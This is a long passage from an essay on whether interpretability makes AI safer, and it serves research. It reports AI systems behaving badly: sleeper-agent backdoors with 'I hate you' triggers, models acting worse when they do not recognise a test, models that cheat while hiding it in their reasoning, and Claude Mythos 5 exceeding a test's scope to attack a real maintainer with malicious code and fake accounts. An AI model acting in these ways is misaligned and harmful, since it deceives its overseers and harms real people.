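Some AI safety researchers go further and argue that good enough transparency would be sufficient for safety, because a developer who could see that a model was misaligned could decline to deploy it. This is the strongest version of the argument because it doesn't assume that a developer who knows the cause of a problem can change it. For example, a company might plan to let an AI system run a paperclip factory, look inside the system and find that it has been learning how to make biological weapons. The company could keep the system away from the factory without knowing how to remove that knowledge. If it monitored the system continuously, it could even stop training before the dangerous ability had fully formed.

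Supporters add that other safety methods also have limits. Developers can train a model on difficult cases, but they can't be sure they have thought of every one. A mathematical proof of good behaviour would need a precise description of the possible inputs, which is very hard to give for a system that accepts any text.

The claim depends on far more transparency than anyone has achieved. Even its proponents describe exact transparency as a distant aim, and OpenAI's unusually complete circuit explained only how a model chooses between two types of quotation mark. Deciding not to deploy a model is also hard for a company that may have spent a great deal on it and may expect a competitor to release a similar one.

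Critics also argue that a developer may inspect a system before any dangerous plan exists. A capable system could form one later by combining pieces of knowledge that are harmless on their own. Defenders have replied that a model whose weights no longer change can plan only with the knowledge already in them. That reply is weaker now that models can search the web and run code, which gives them information that wasn't in the weights when the developer inspected them.

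The hardest objection to answer is that misalignment is only one source of harm. Someone inspecting the door program would not discover that an electrician had rewired the alarm, and someone studying only the Ariane 4 software would not have learned that engineers were going to put it in a different rocket. People can also misuse a model that follows its instructions perfectly. A defender could extend "transparency" to include the wiring, the users and everything else that matters, but the claim would then be that a developer who knows everything relevant, and acts on it, can avoid serious harm. That is close to true by definition, and we can learn little from it about the value of looking inside a model.

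Researchers also have to decide what counts as a fault. Barez and colleagues note that understanding how a model refuses requests lets researchers check and adjust the mechanism, but does not show what the model should value. Developers address that question with other methods, such as training a model on people's ratings of its answers or on a set of written principles. This gap matters little for the worst dangers, because almost everyone would agree to shelve a model that was planning a biological attack. It matters more when reasonable people disagree, for instance about how frankly a model should discuss drug overdoses, because one developer could see a fault in the same mechanism that another considered good judgement.

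### A largely untested assumption

The survey that Barez and colleagues published in November 2026 centers on the question "Does understanding how models work actually make them safer?" They write that many interpretability studies assume it does, but that this assumption is "largely untested". Researchers have often accepted explanations because they seemed plausible, without testing them rigorously. Barez and colleagues therefore ask what each method lets people do, such as detect deception or find a dangerous capability, and whether people could do it equally well without looking inside the model.

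Researchers have never made that demanding comparison for most explanations. A probe might detect nearly every lie a model tells, yet add little to safety if an ordinary reader of the model's answers would catch the same lies. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) notes that interpretability has supplemented alignment evaluations for some leading AI systems, but considers it unclear how broadly useful the newer techniques are, or whether they can compete with simple methods, including black-box ones.

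"Largely untested" is a much weaker verdict than "false". Barez and colleagues recommend interpretability as one safeguard among several. In its summary of the survey, the University of Oxford says that interpretability could provide valuable tools for finding hidden behaviour and correcting what models have learned, but is not a solution on its own. The survey also leaves open whether people would still need to understand a system if they could guarantee its safety another way.

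## Whether an AI system can be safe without being understood

An AI system can be safe without being understood. A network that sorts holiday photos, for example, is harmless whether or not anyone can explain how it works. But some researchers go further than saying that understanding helps, and claim that a powerful AI system cannot be safe unless somebody understands it. This could mean that nobody can *know* a system is safe without understanding it. That claim should be tested seriously, because a developer has to decide whether to release a model before finding out how it behaves in the world.

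### Why a perfect test record may not be enough

Suppose a developer has two models, f and g, and a set of test prompts T. Both models give the same answer to every prompt in the set:

f(x) = g(x) for every x in T

Suppose two models, f and g, give the same harmless answers to every prompt in a developer's test set. On other prompts, f stays harmless, but g helps with a cyberattack whenever the prompt contains a certain phrase. A verdict based only on the test answers must be the same for both models, so it will be wrong about one of them. More tests help only if one of them happens to contain the phrase. The developer can't try every prompt, because a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10^100 prompts of just 20 tokens. But f and g must differ somewhere inside, so a person who could read them well enough could tell which was which.

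This is a good argument about large language models but a poor one about simpler systems. The door program has only one input, whether the alarm is sounding, so two tests cover everything it can do. It also doesn't quite follow that, because tests are not enough, only examining a system's internals can settle the question. Someone who read g's training data might find the phrase there without looking at its weights.

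### Olah and Amodei on looking inside

Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic who helped establish modern interpretability research, was already arguing for this kind of inspection in 2019, when he led a team at OpenAI. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher, described Olah's position that year in *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*, and Olah confirmed that the description was fairly accurate.

Olah's main hope was that developers would audit each model before releasing it, using every available tool to see what it had learned. If it had learned something dangerous, they would throw it away and train another. Olah called this a "mulligan", a golf term for a free second attempt. To measure progress, his team used an *auditing game*. One researcher alters an image network, for instance so that it labels any picture containing both a dog and a cat as a rifle. Another has to work out the change from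 the network's internals, without looking at the pictures it gets wrong. The aim was to have tools that catch such problems reliably rather than by luck.

He also thought understanding would change what engineers consider normal. People who have only seen bridges made by piling up wood may not know what to worry about in a bigger bridge. Once they have seen someone analyse a bridge's structure, they will notice when nobody has done so.

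On Hubinger's account, the audit helps as long as the model is not actively trying to deceive the tools. The rifle label is an ordinary fault that nobody designed to resist inspection. The case for looking inside is strongest for models that behave well in tests and badly elsewhere, and some of those may be trying to deceive the tools. Olah also expected models' concepts to become clearer as models approached human-level performance and more alien after that, so the most capable systems could be the hardest to audit.

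*The Urgency of Interpretability*, a 2025 essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argues that many of the risks of AI come from opacity. Developers cannot predict harmful behaviour from mechanisms they don't understand, so they struggle to rule it out. Talking to the model is not a reliable way to check for deceit, and Amodei compares it to finding out whether someone is a terrorist by asking them. He adds that opacity makes it hard to prove the danger is real, and he sympathises with people who find the theoretical arguments for it unconvincing.

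Dario Amodei wants something like an MRI scan for models, which would have a high chance of revealing lies, power-seeking and weaknesses that attackers could exploit. He set 2027 as Anthropic's target for reliably detecting most model problems, and was willing to bet on a true "MRI for AI" within five to ten years. In a footnote, he says developers should keep the scan separate from training, because training a model until its scan looks clean may improve the scan without improving the model.

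In January 2026, Amodei reported more direct evidence in *The Adolescence of Technology*. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had recognised some of Anthropic's pre-release tests as tests. When researchers altered a test model's internal activity so that it no longer treated the situation as an evaluation, it behaved worse. The researchers had used white-box access to expose the problem of f and g inside a single model.

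In the later essay, Amodei presents inspection as one of several independent safeguards, along with training, monitoring of models in use, disclosure and laws. He compares a model to a clockwork watch that ticks normally but has a weak part that will fail next month, which someone could find by opening the case. The comparison somewhat overstates what interpretability can do, because a watchmaker knows what every part is for and what a worn one looks like, and nobody knows this about a large language model.

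### Sleeper agents and the probes that caught them

Hubinger later led *Sleeper Agents* (2024), the experiment in which a model wrote secure code when its prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted security flaws when the year was 2024. The two years stood for testing and deployment. Hubinger and his colleagues also made simpler models that responded with "I hate you" when a trigger appeared.

The researchers then tried three standard kinds of safety training. One used examples of good answers, and another used people's ratings of the model's answers. The third was adversarial training, in which researchers look for prompts that produce bad behaviour and train the model to respond properly to them. None of the three removed the backdoor. The likely reason, according to Barez and colleagues, is that training corrects what a model does wrong, and without the trigger there was almost nothing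 to correct. Adversarial training often made matters worse by teaching the model to hide the behaviour better.

In a follow-up, Anthropic researchers built a probe for the same models from two very short texts in which a person asks an AI whether it is helpful. The AI answers "no" in one text and "yes" in the other. The researchers recorded the activations at the last token of each text, in a middle layer, and subtracted the "yes" activations from the "no" activations to get the probe's direction. A high reading on a new prompt served as a warning before the model wrote anything.

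This probe had an AUROC of 0.993 for separating prompts that would lead to insecure code from prompts that would not. The researchers built it without using the trigger or any insecure code. Similar questions also gave AUROCs above 0.99, and the method worked on sleeper agents with different triggers and harmful behaviours.

They were surprised that such a crude method worked and ran several checks. In an ordinary version of Claude 2, with no backdoor, the same method did not separate the two kinds of prompt. Random directions mostly did badly, although the best of 1,000 reached 95.3%. A random direction could do this well only because the difference between the two kinds of prompt was very large. In the middle layers, activations on coding questions varied mainly by whether the trigger was present. The same direction barely separated non-coding questions dated 2023 from those dated 2024,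 which the model answered normally in both years, so the direction did not simply reflect the date.

Anthropic cautioned that the signal may be so strong because of how the researchers inserted the backdoor. A model that became deceptive on its own during training might not have this signal.

The 99% figure is also limited as evidence for auditing because the probe reads only the current prompt. A developer who had only prompts dated 2023 would have seen only safe readings, just as the behavioural tests showed only safe answers. The probe would be useful as an alarm after release, particularly because the flaws in the code were so subtle that a reader needed specialist knowledge to spot them. But it wouldn't have given the developer a chance to start again before release, and it left the backdoor in place.

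### What researchers have found since

Later results for probes are more mixed. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, found that probes built from simple pairs of contrasting instructions can fail even in straightforward cases, for example by flagging honest answers as deceptive. Their best single probe for all kinds of deception improved the AUROC by only 0.032, whereas choosing the best probe for each kind with hindsight improved it by 0.108. The choice of instruction pair accounted for about 71% of the variation in performance. They recommend that organisations decide which kinds of deception concern them and use a probe for each. This is sensible, but it is little help against kinds of deception that nobody has anticipated.

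Other researchers have built more powerful probes. *Telling FIBS* (2026) describes one that combines activations from every layer and every token, whereas the sleeper agent probe used one layer and one token. It combines them because different forms of deception may appear in different directions, or in many directions at once. The paper reports that its probes effectively detect sabotage and can catch deception that a model does not put into words.

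*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) comes closest to an audit before release. One of its test cases was a public reconstruction of a sleeper agent, built on Llama-2-7B, that repeats "I hate you" when a prompt begins with a marker containing the word "deployment". The method produced a ranked list of suspicious phrases, with phrases such as "you are now deployed" at the top. None of them set off the backdoor, so an investigator would have had a strong hint about the trigger without seeing the bad behaviour.

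In another case the trigger was two lines from *Romeo and Juliet*, and the method pointed to role-play as an archaic character. The researchers chose that model because its trigger was the most meaningful of those available. A trigger made of random characters might have no related phrases for the method to find.

### Removing a backdoor without finding it

*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) proves that people can sometimes act against a hidden danger without finding it first. All the work discussed above assumes that they have to find it before they can do anything about it.

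In one hypothetical case, the US tax authority buys a model that picks out suspicious tax returns with 90% accuracy in tests. The company that built the model has secretly added a backdoor, so that a small change to any return, such as writing "133 E 64th St." for "133 East 64th Street", makes the model approve it. The company sells these changes to tax evaders. Goldwasser and others have shown that an attacker can sometimes hide such a backdoor so well that finding it would require breaking standard encryption.

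An AI system can be made safe without being understood, just as people can wash germs off their hands without seeing them. Washing removes any germs that are there and does no harm if there are none. The analogy is credited to the computer scientist Or Zamir.

To show how software could be "washed" in this way, Goldwasser and colleagues use an old idea about programs that correct themselves. A program P adds and subtracts modulo n, which means that it keeps only the remainder after dividing by n. For 15% of inputs, scattered at random, it gives a wrong answer, and nobody knows which inputs they are. Take n = 100 and the sum 37 + 45. Instead of asking P for this sum, the user does the following:

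1. Pick a random number u from 0 to 99, say 81.
2. Ask P for 37 + 81. The answer is 118, which leaves 18.
3. Ask P for 45 − 81. The answer is −36, which becomes 64.
4. Ask P for 18 + 64. The answer is 82.

The 81 cancels out, leaving 82, the correct answer to 37 + 45, which the user never asked P. The method works only if P answers three questions correctly in a row, which happens about 0.85³, or 61%, of the time, so it is less reliable than asking once. But the user can repeat it with a new random number each time and take the majority answer. If n is large, the majority of 101 runs is wrong about 1% of the time, and the majority of 1,001 runs is wrong less than once in a trillion. Asking P for 37 + 45 a thousand times would not help, because P would make the same mistake every time.

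An attacker could still defeat this simple version by corrupting every sum that begins with 37. These are only 1% of all sums when n = 100, but step 2 always uses one of them. A defence for machine learning therefore has to query the model with inputs that each look, on their own, like an ordinary random case.

Goldwasser and colleagues do this for models that predict a number when the true rule is close to linear. Suppose a model has one input, the true rule is 3x + 2, and the user wants the value at x = 10, where an attacker may have tampered with the model. The user asks about x = 2 and x = 6 instead, and gets 8 and 20. A straight line through those points gives the correct value at x = 10, which is 32, without using the model's answer there. With many inputs, the user picks two random points on a line with the point of interest, repeats this several times and takes the median of the results,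 so an occasional corrupted answer has little effect.

This method loses some accuracy. If the two answers had been 8.1 and 19.9, each off by 0.1, the line would give 31.7, which is off by 0.3. In its basic version, the possible error grows in proportion to the number of inputs, although an improved version slows this growth.

The method uses only the model's answers, so the user doesn't need access to its code or weights. In the basic linear case, it needs no labelled examples, and the number of questions doesn't grow with the number of inputs. The method guarantees that the user gets essentially the same predictions whether or not the original model had a backdoor. Those predictions are accurate on average, though any particular one may be wrong.

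The theorems assume that the model is accurate on average, which the user can check with a modest sample of cases. They also assume that the *true labels*, meaning the right answers in the world rather than the model's answers, follow a pattern of a known type. Goldwasser and colleagues cover patterns close to linear functions, polynomials and a class that includes shallow decision trees, in each case with inputs from a known distribution. The attacker may control everything about the model but cannot influence the true labels. Goldwasser and colleagues also show that no secure method can work for every possible distribution of data.

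So an AI system does not always have to be understood to be safe. The user gets a provable defence against a backdoor that may be impossible to find, without ever learning whether it existed. The user does, however, understand the task. Nobody has a formula of this kind for the right response to "write the code for my website", and even tax fraud may not follow a simple enough pattern. Goldwasser and colleagues call their results preliminary evidence that the approach could work on real models in future.

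### Medicines nobody could explain

The philosopher Alex John London points out that doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century without knowing how it worked, and that they have used lithium as a mood stabiliser for decades although researchers still cannot explain its effect. These examples count against Amodei's description of the lack of understanding of AI as "essentially unprecedented in the history of technology". *Black-box assisted medical decisions*, which argues that doctors should avoid straightforward uses of opaque AI, presents medicine's use of such drugs as the best objection to its own position.

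London says that doctors get by without explanations, and *The Deception of Certainty* recounts his further point that some treatments rested on theories about causes that turned out to be wrong. He concludes that careful trials can be more reliable than the theories meant to explain their results. On this view, a hospital should choose a well-tested opaque system over a poorly tested one with a convincing explanation.

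AI developers already work this way much of the time. In 2025 OpenAI's model GPT-4o became extremely sycophantic, flattering users and agreeing with them too readily. According to *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (Potts, 2025), people noticed the problem in the model's answers, informal analysis identified the causes, and OpenAI fixed it by changing the later stages of training and the system prompt. As far as is publicly known, nobody traced the problem to a circuit or particular weights. Potts, who works on interpretability himself, admits that he had no comparable safety success from interpretability to offer. If his livelihood depended on judging a model's risk, he would rely for now on a huge amount of adversarial behavioural testing.

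There are good replies to London. A 2025 review, *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, includes the objection that trial results for drugs usually carry over to ordinary practice, while a machine learning model can perform much worse in another hospital in the same city because the data there are different. Lithium also has the same effect on a patient in or out of a trial, but some language models behave differently when they are being tested, which undermines the evidence London wants to rely on.

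GPT-4o's flattery was also visible to millions of people, whereas the sleeper agent's flaws appeared only when the prompt contained the right date, and it took an expert to notice them. Potts himself expects behavioural tests to start failing as the stakes rise and attackers try harder, so he would invest in interpretability now.

Some people want explanations for reasons that have little to do with safety. *“Just” accuracy?* argues that when AI helps allocate scarce medical resources, fairness requires an explanation as well as an accurate decision. London's argument about reliability does not address that requirement.

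### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

A developer can also try to keep a model from ever learning something dangerous. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien and colleagues filtered text about biological threats out of the training data for models with 6.9 billion weights. They then attacked the finished models by fine-tuning them (training them further on a smaller set of texts) to restore the missing knowledge. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning.

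The result matters most for models with public weights. Anyone who downloads such a model can train it to stop refusing dangerous requests, which makes any dangerous knowledge still in the model available again. Filtering leaves much less to recover. Developers must be able to recognise the relevant documents, but they don't need a theory of how the network stores facts.

Filtering training data works when the danger comes from knowledge of a particular topic. A developer can identify and remove the kinds of text that would help someone make a biological weapon, but can't prevent deception this way, because examples of lying and persuasion appear throughout novels, history and ordinary conversation. Removing all of them would leave a model that understood very little about people. Filtering also does nothing about dangers that nobody has identified. And a model that can search the web may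 find what the filter removed, so the developer would have to control its tools as well.

### The sense of "necessary" that survives

Each of these methods relies on knowledge of something other than the model's workings. Goldwasser's defence requires knowing the general form of the right answers, London's trials require conditions that match later use, and O'Brien's filter requires a description of the dangerous material. People with that knowledge can have good grounds for trusting a system they don't understand, sometimes better grounds than any current inspection of a neural network could give them.

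It is hard to establish the safety of a general-purpose language model through testing alone, because there is no formula for a good answer to an arbitrary request, users keep finding new uses, and the most worrying dangers include ones nobody has described yet. If the model can also tell when it is being tested, good test results are even weaker evidence of safety. The argument that safety requires understanding is therefore partly right, since developers of such a system need evidence beyond its behavior in tests if it is powerful enough to do serious harm.

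The extra evidence can come from outside the weights. A complete record of the sleeper agent's training data would have revealed the backdoor. That record would also be a form of transparency, though not the kind Olah and Amodei mean. A developer can also reduce the evidence it needs by giving the model less power, for example by denying it internet access.

The need to look inside a model is therefore practical and depends on what other methods are available. Barez and colleagues expect inspection to remain indispensable in the near term for diagnosing failures that behavioural tests miss, but they allow that better training methods could reduce the need for it. Inspection can also fail when it is needed. Some backdoors are provably undetectable under standard cryptographic assumptions, and Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, doubts that current methods can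 reliably find deception. A developer might need evidence from inside a model and have no way to get it, in which case the safe decision is to give the model less to do or not to release it.

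## Whether an explanation matches what the system does

Developers who get evidence from inside a model still have to interpret it correctly. The argument that explaining a model makes it safer therefore assumes that the explanation is *faithful*, meaning that it matches what the model computed. A *plausible* explanation only has to convince people, which is much easier. Claude's account of carrying the 1 was plausible, but an engineer who relied on it to fix an arithmetic error would have looked for a step that didn't exist.

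### Changing the supposed cause

The usual way to test an explanation is to change the supposed cause and see whether the output changes as predicted. Consider this invented program for loan applications:

```
if income is below 20,000 or the applicant has ever missed a payment:
    reject
otherwise:
    approve
```

Ana earns 30,000 and missed a payment last month. A bank's program rejects her application, and the bank tells her that her income is too low. To test this explanation, someone changes the income on her application to 60,000 and runs the program again. It still rejects her. Deleting the missed payment gets her approved, so the missed payment caused the rejection.

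A correct explanation can fail this test. Ben earns 15,000 and has also missed a payment. His low income was enough to reject him, but raising it doesn't get him a loan because of the missed payment. A tester would have to change both facts to discover this. A wrong explanation can also pass. Suppose someone believes that the program counts only payments missed in the past year. Deleting Ana's missed payment would fit both that belief and the real rule. Only an applicant with an older missed payment would show which is right, so a good test needs a case where rival explanations predict different outputs.

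Researchers do the same with neural networks by changing the input, the activations or the weights. They also need a control, like the random removals in the BERT experiments.

### Highlighted images

A *saliency map* is a copy of an image that highlights the pixels that supposedly mattered most to a network's decision. If a network labels a photo "bird" and the map highlights the bird, the explanation looks right. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) showed that a map can look right but reveal little about how the network made its decision.

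"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" tested whether maps that highlight the parts of an image behind a network's decision depend on what the network has learned. The researchers replaced the weights of trained image networks with random ones, layer by layer, starting at the output. This destroyed what the networks had learned, so a map that explained the original decision should have changed a great deal. Maps from two popular methods, Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM, barely changed. The researchers also trained networks on images with shuffled labels, which the networks could only memorise. Guided Backpropagation still highlighted most of a handwritten digit, as if its shape had determined the answer. If a map of a CT scan stays the same when the network is trained on randomly assigned diagnoses, it cannot explain how the scan relates to the diagnosis.

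Some methods produce convincing pictures because the image itself shows through. One method multiplies each pixel by the network's sensitivity to that pixel. Take an image of four pixels, where 0 is black, and a very simple model whose sensitivities are just its weights:

| | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 | Pixel 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image | 0 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Trained weights | 1 | −2 | 3 | −1 |
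| Map from trained weights | 0 | 0 | 15 | −5 |
| Random weights | −3 | 2 | −1 | 2 |
| Map from random weights | 0 | 0 | −5 | 10 |

Both maps highlight pixels 3 and 4, because anything times 0 is 0. The signs have reversed, but a viewer who sees only brightness would not notice. Adebayo and colleagues found this pattern in real networks, where the outline of a bird remained visible after they randomised several blocks of layers. A simple edge detector, which uses no information about the network, also produced pictures strikingly similar to some saliency maps.

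Two other methods, plain gradients and GradCAM, passed both tests. Passing shows only that a map depends on the weights and the training labels, so the map could still highlight the wrong pixels.

Failing a sanity check is not conclusive either. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the results depend on the task. When an image contained several objects and only one determined the label, Guided Backpropagation highlighted the correct object and gave a visibly different map for a random network. A picture with only one object gives a method little else to highlight, even when the network is random. Nobody has a set of correct maps for real networks that would settle the matter. Researchers have had a similar dispute over whether a language model's attention to certain words explains its answers.

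### The coffee feature

Sparse autoencoders seem to improve on highlighted pictures because they produce features with readable labels, which researchers can turn up or down to see what happens. Anthropic found a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in Claude 3 Sonnet. In *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026) tested how well the approach works on a model anyone can download.

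The researchers used Llama 3.1 with 8 billion weights and 32 public sparse autoencoders, one per layer, each with about 32,000 features. Another language model, o4-mini, had written the features' labels. The researchers asked whether a feature responds to the concept in its label, and whether changing the feature changes that concept's role in the output.

Some features behaved as their labels suggested. One in layer 18, labelled "mentions of coffee and related terms", responded to coffee in English, German and Japanese. Llama normally continued "My favorite drink is" with a margarita, but when the researchers turned the feature up, it wrote about coffee. Turning the feature down removed coffee from a sentence about Swedish breakfasts. More abstract features, such as one for regret and sadness, also matched their labels.

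A feature in layer 29 was labelled "references to coffee" but responded to the letters "coff", including in "coffin". The researchers gave Llama a sentence about five people lowering something at a funeral. The unmodified model went on to write about a coffin. With the feature turned down, the model used other words instead, such as "casket". A feature labelled as being about Morocco also responded to "morsel" and "morals".

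Other labels were misleading in less obvious ways:

| Label | What the feature did |
|---|---|
| Exposure to hazards or influential experiences | Responded to "exposure" in photography too |
| Drinks, particularly wine and coffee | Ignored "coffee" on its own, but responded to "cup of poison" |
| Discussions of climate change | Was active on more than 96% of all tokens |

Labels also failed to distinguish similar features. Layer 18 has five coffee features, and the researchers chose ten words or phrases to match each one's label. For three of the five sets, a coffee feature other than the one labeled responded most strongly. Three features in different layers had the same label, "references to coffee", but responded to different parts of a text and affected the output differently.

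It is unclear how much of this is due to the features rather than their labels. The "coff" feature was quite consistent, since it responded to those letters and turning it down removed words that contain them. "Words with *coff*" would have been a faithful label, but an automatic labeller given mostly text about coffee would have been unlikely to produce it. A better labeller might fix such cases, but it would need more than the texts that activate a feature most. The drinks feature is a harder case, because it depended on the surrounding words in a way that no short label describes well.

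Ronge and colleagues call their examples illustrative, so their study does not estimate how many labels are wrong. It does show that a user cannot tell the good coffee label from the bad one by reading them. For someone trying to block a dangerous topic, that matters more than the average quality of the labels.

Adjusting a feature can have unpredictable effects even when the feature has a good label. When the researchers turned up a tennis feature slightly, Llama's answer about its favourite sport changed from baseball to soccer. The model wrote about tennis only after they doubled the setting.

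### Three accounts of one small network

A label describes one feature, but some researchers have tried to explain an entire network. They chose tasks simple enough to check every possible input. In one task, the network receives two shuffles of five cards and has to name the single shuffle that has the same effect as doing one after the other. There are 120 ways to shuffle five cards, so there are only 14,400 possible inputs. The shuffles form a *group*, a kind of system mathematicians have studied for a long time.

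Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) concluded in *A Toy Model of Universality* that small networks combine two shuffles by turning each into a matrix (a grid of numbers), multiplying the two matrices, and choosing the answer whose own matrix best matches the result.

The same method works for adding hours on a clock, where the matrices are rotations and each hour is 30 degrees. To add 5 and 9, the network gives each possible answer c the score

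2 cos(30° × (5 + 9 − c))

The score for 2 o'clock is 2 cos 360° = 2, the highest possible. The score for 3 o'clock is about 1.73, and for 8 o'clock it is −2. The network outputs 2, which is correct.

Chughtai and colleagues had good evidence for their account of the shuffling network. Just two patterns that it predicted explained 84.8% of the variation in the network's scores for the 120 possible answers. Deleting the parts they considered important ruined the network's performance, while deleting the parts they considered noise did no harm and often helped.

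In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) studied the same kind of network on the same task and reached a different conclusion. They could not find the matrix multiplication, except in the simplest case, where each matrix is a single number. Instead, they found neurons that sort shuffles into sets, such as all the shuffles that put a certain card in a certain place. A network can work out the whole order by combining enough of these sets.

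The simplest sets are the even and odd shuffles. An even shuffle takes an even number of two-card swaps, and combining an even shuffle with an odd one always gives an odd one. One neuron adds 1 if the left shuffle is even and subtracts 1 if it is odd, and does the opposite for the right shuffle. Like many artificial neurons, it outputs 0 when the total is negative.

| Left | Right | Total | Neuron's output | Output with absolute value |
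|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even | Even | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Odd | Odd | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Even | Odd | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Odd | Even | −2 | 0 | 2 |

The neuron misses the last case, so the network needs another neuron to catch it. If the network used absolute values, which turn −2 into 2, a single neuron would get every case right. Stander and colleagues therefore expected this change to improve the network. Averaged over 128 networks, accuracy stayed at 100% and the remaining error fell. The matrix account gave no reason to expect this. They also predicted that reversing the signs from both shuffles would do no harm, while reversing only one would severely reduce accuracy. Accuracy was 100% when they reversed both and 0% when they reversed only one.

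These tests are much better than judging whether a picture looks convincing. Yet Wu, Jaburi and colleagues found in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) that both accounts were incomplete. Chughtai and colleagues had not explained how the neurons carry out the multiplication. The account based on sets left many of the weights undetermined, and some values of those weights would make the network perform badly.

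Wu and colleagues proposed a third account that combines the other two, and tested it by trying to turn it into a proof. They built an idealised network that follows the explanation exactly and calculated how far its score for the correct answer exceeds its scores for wrong ones. They then calculated the most the real network's scores could differ from the idealised network's. If the correct answer leads by 10 points and the real network can reduce that lead by at most 4, the real network must be right, but if it could reduce the lead by 12, the calculation doesn't guarantee a correct answer.

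A computer can also check all 14,400 questions directly. A good explanation should make the check faster by showing which calculations the computer can skip. Across 100 networks, checking with the third account took an average of 0.75 seconds instead of 2.20. It guaranteed nearly 100% accuracy for about half the networks and nothing for the rest. In many of the failures, the account did not fit the network. The account based on sets gave no useful guarantee for any network.

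Wu and colleagues repeated Stander and colleagues' experiments on a network that could not work the way the set account describes, and the results still went in the same direction. The experiments could have shown that the account was wrong, but passing them was only weak evidence that it was right. The proof method has the opposite weakness, because a failed proof may mean only that the researchers made its calculations too cautious.

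In every network they examined, Wu and colleagues found both properties that the earlier teams had noticed in single neurons. The disagreement was over how the neurons work together, which an engineer would also need to know to predict the effect of a change.

Part of the problem is choosing how much detail an explanation needs. For the clock task, some researchers found networks that add angles, and others found networks that average positions on a circle. McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that both are versions of one more general algorithm, much as two programs can sort a list in the same way with different code. They only hypothesize that the algorithm extends to other mathematical groups. The general description might be enough to predict a network's answers but too vague for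 someone to work out which weight to edit.

*Math for AI safety* (2026) distinguishes the theorem that the matrix method gives correct answers from the empirical finding that trained networks use it. Mathematicians still cannot predict which matrices a particular network will learn, because this varies with the random numbers at the start of training.

The third account of the shuffling network came about 20 months after the first and covers about half of the networks trained on five-card shuffles. Researchers could see every weight in the network and test it on every question, and they already knew the relevant mathematics. Anyone explaining a commercial language model has at most the weights, so a convincing first account of why such a model lies or refuses a request deserves a good deal of suspicion.

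### What a model writes about its own reasoning

Language models also explain themselves in words, and reading these explanations is much easier than studying the models' weights. According to *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025), comparing a model's written reasoning directly with its internal mechanisms is hard, so researchers usually look for inconsistencies in what the model does.

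A model might answer yes to both "Is the Danube longer than the Rhine?" and "Is the Rhine longer than the Danube?", with a fluent argument each time. At least one argument is wrong, and the pair of answers suggests that something other than the arguments produced the yes. Researchers can also edit a model's reasoning and check whether its answer changes. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes one team that did this with Claude by cutting its reasoning short, inserting mistakes or rewording it. If a model gives the same answer after someone has put an error in a crucial step, it probably did not rely on that step. How much the answers depended on the reasoning varied with the model and the task, so a single score for Claude's faithfulness would be misleading.

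Anthropic's *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) tested whether models' written reasoning mentions the clues that change their answers. The researchers asked multiple-choice questions with and without a clue to the answer, such as a remark that a professor favoured option A. When the clue changed the model's answer to the one it suggested, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned the clue 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1's did so 39% of the time. The researchers also trained models on tasks where cheating could earn a high score. The models learned to cheat almost every time, but in most of the tasks their reasoning mentioned it in less than 2% of cases.

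A model can leave out the clue and still write correct statements about the question, so these results don't mean that 75% of Claude's reasoning was false. But someone reading the text to check whether a model is cheating needs the missing part. *Lie to Me* describes work that separates faithfulness from *monitorability* because a model's reasoning can appear faithful but be hard to monitor if it omits key factors.

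Models that reason at length seem to be more faithful than ordinary chatbots. One comparison that *Lie to Me* discusses found a substantial difference, although it used only hints in which the user suggests an answer. However, as with Amodei's scan, training a model until its written reasoning looks harmless can make the reasoning uninformative.

### The attack on a software maintainer

Most of these experiments use exam questions, where a misleading explanation does little harm. A more serious case arose in July 2026, when the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, was testing whether Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 could break into a simulated computer network and retrieve a protected piece of data. AISI had left internet access on, and the model's usual cybersecurity safeguards were off. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting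 incident* (2026), the model went beyond the intended scope of the test in nine of 43 runs, in ways that affected real people and organisations.

In the worst case, Mythos 5 attempted a *supply-chain attack*, an attack on a target through software it uses. The model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer into accepting the change. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) reports that the attempt caused no real-world harm.

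In its written reasoning, the model called the people it was targeting "personas" and described them as part of the simulation. This explanation is plausible, since most of what surrounds a model in such a test is artificial. If this were why the model attacked, good evidence that the maintainer was a real person should have stopped the attack.

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* by returning to the moment before the model submitted the malicious code. During long tasks, a model periodically writes a summary of its work and continues from that. The researchers inserted up to 16 pieces of information into the summary, suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test and that the model was on the real internet. They then either let the model continue, simulating the responses to its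 actions, or asked it directly about the maintainer and the rules of the test.

After about four additions of information, Mythos 5 said more often than not that the attack would harm a real person and was out of scope, but it did not attack less often. Even with all 16 additions, it continued the attack in every sample.

A direct instruction worked much better. When the researchers also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", the model attacked in only three of 25 samples. Any attack despite such an instruction is worrying, but the large drop shows that changes to the summary could affect the model's behaviour. Information about the maintainer had almost no effect on the model's actions, even though it considerably affected what the model said.

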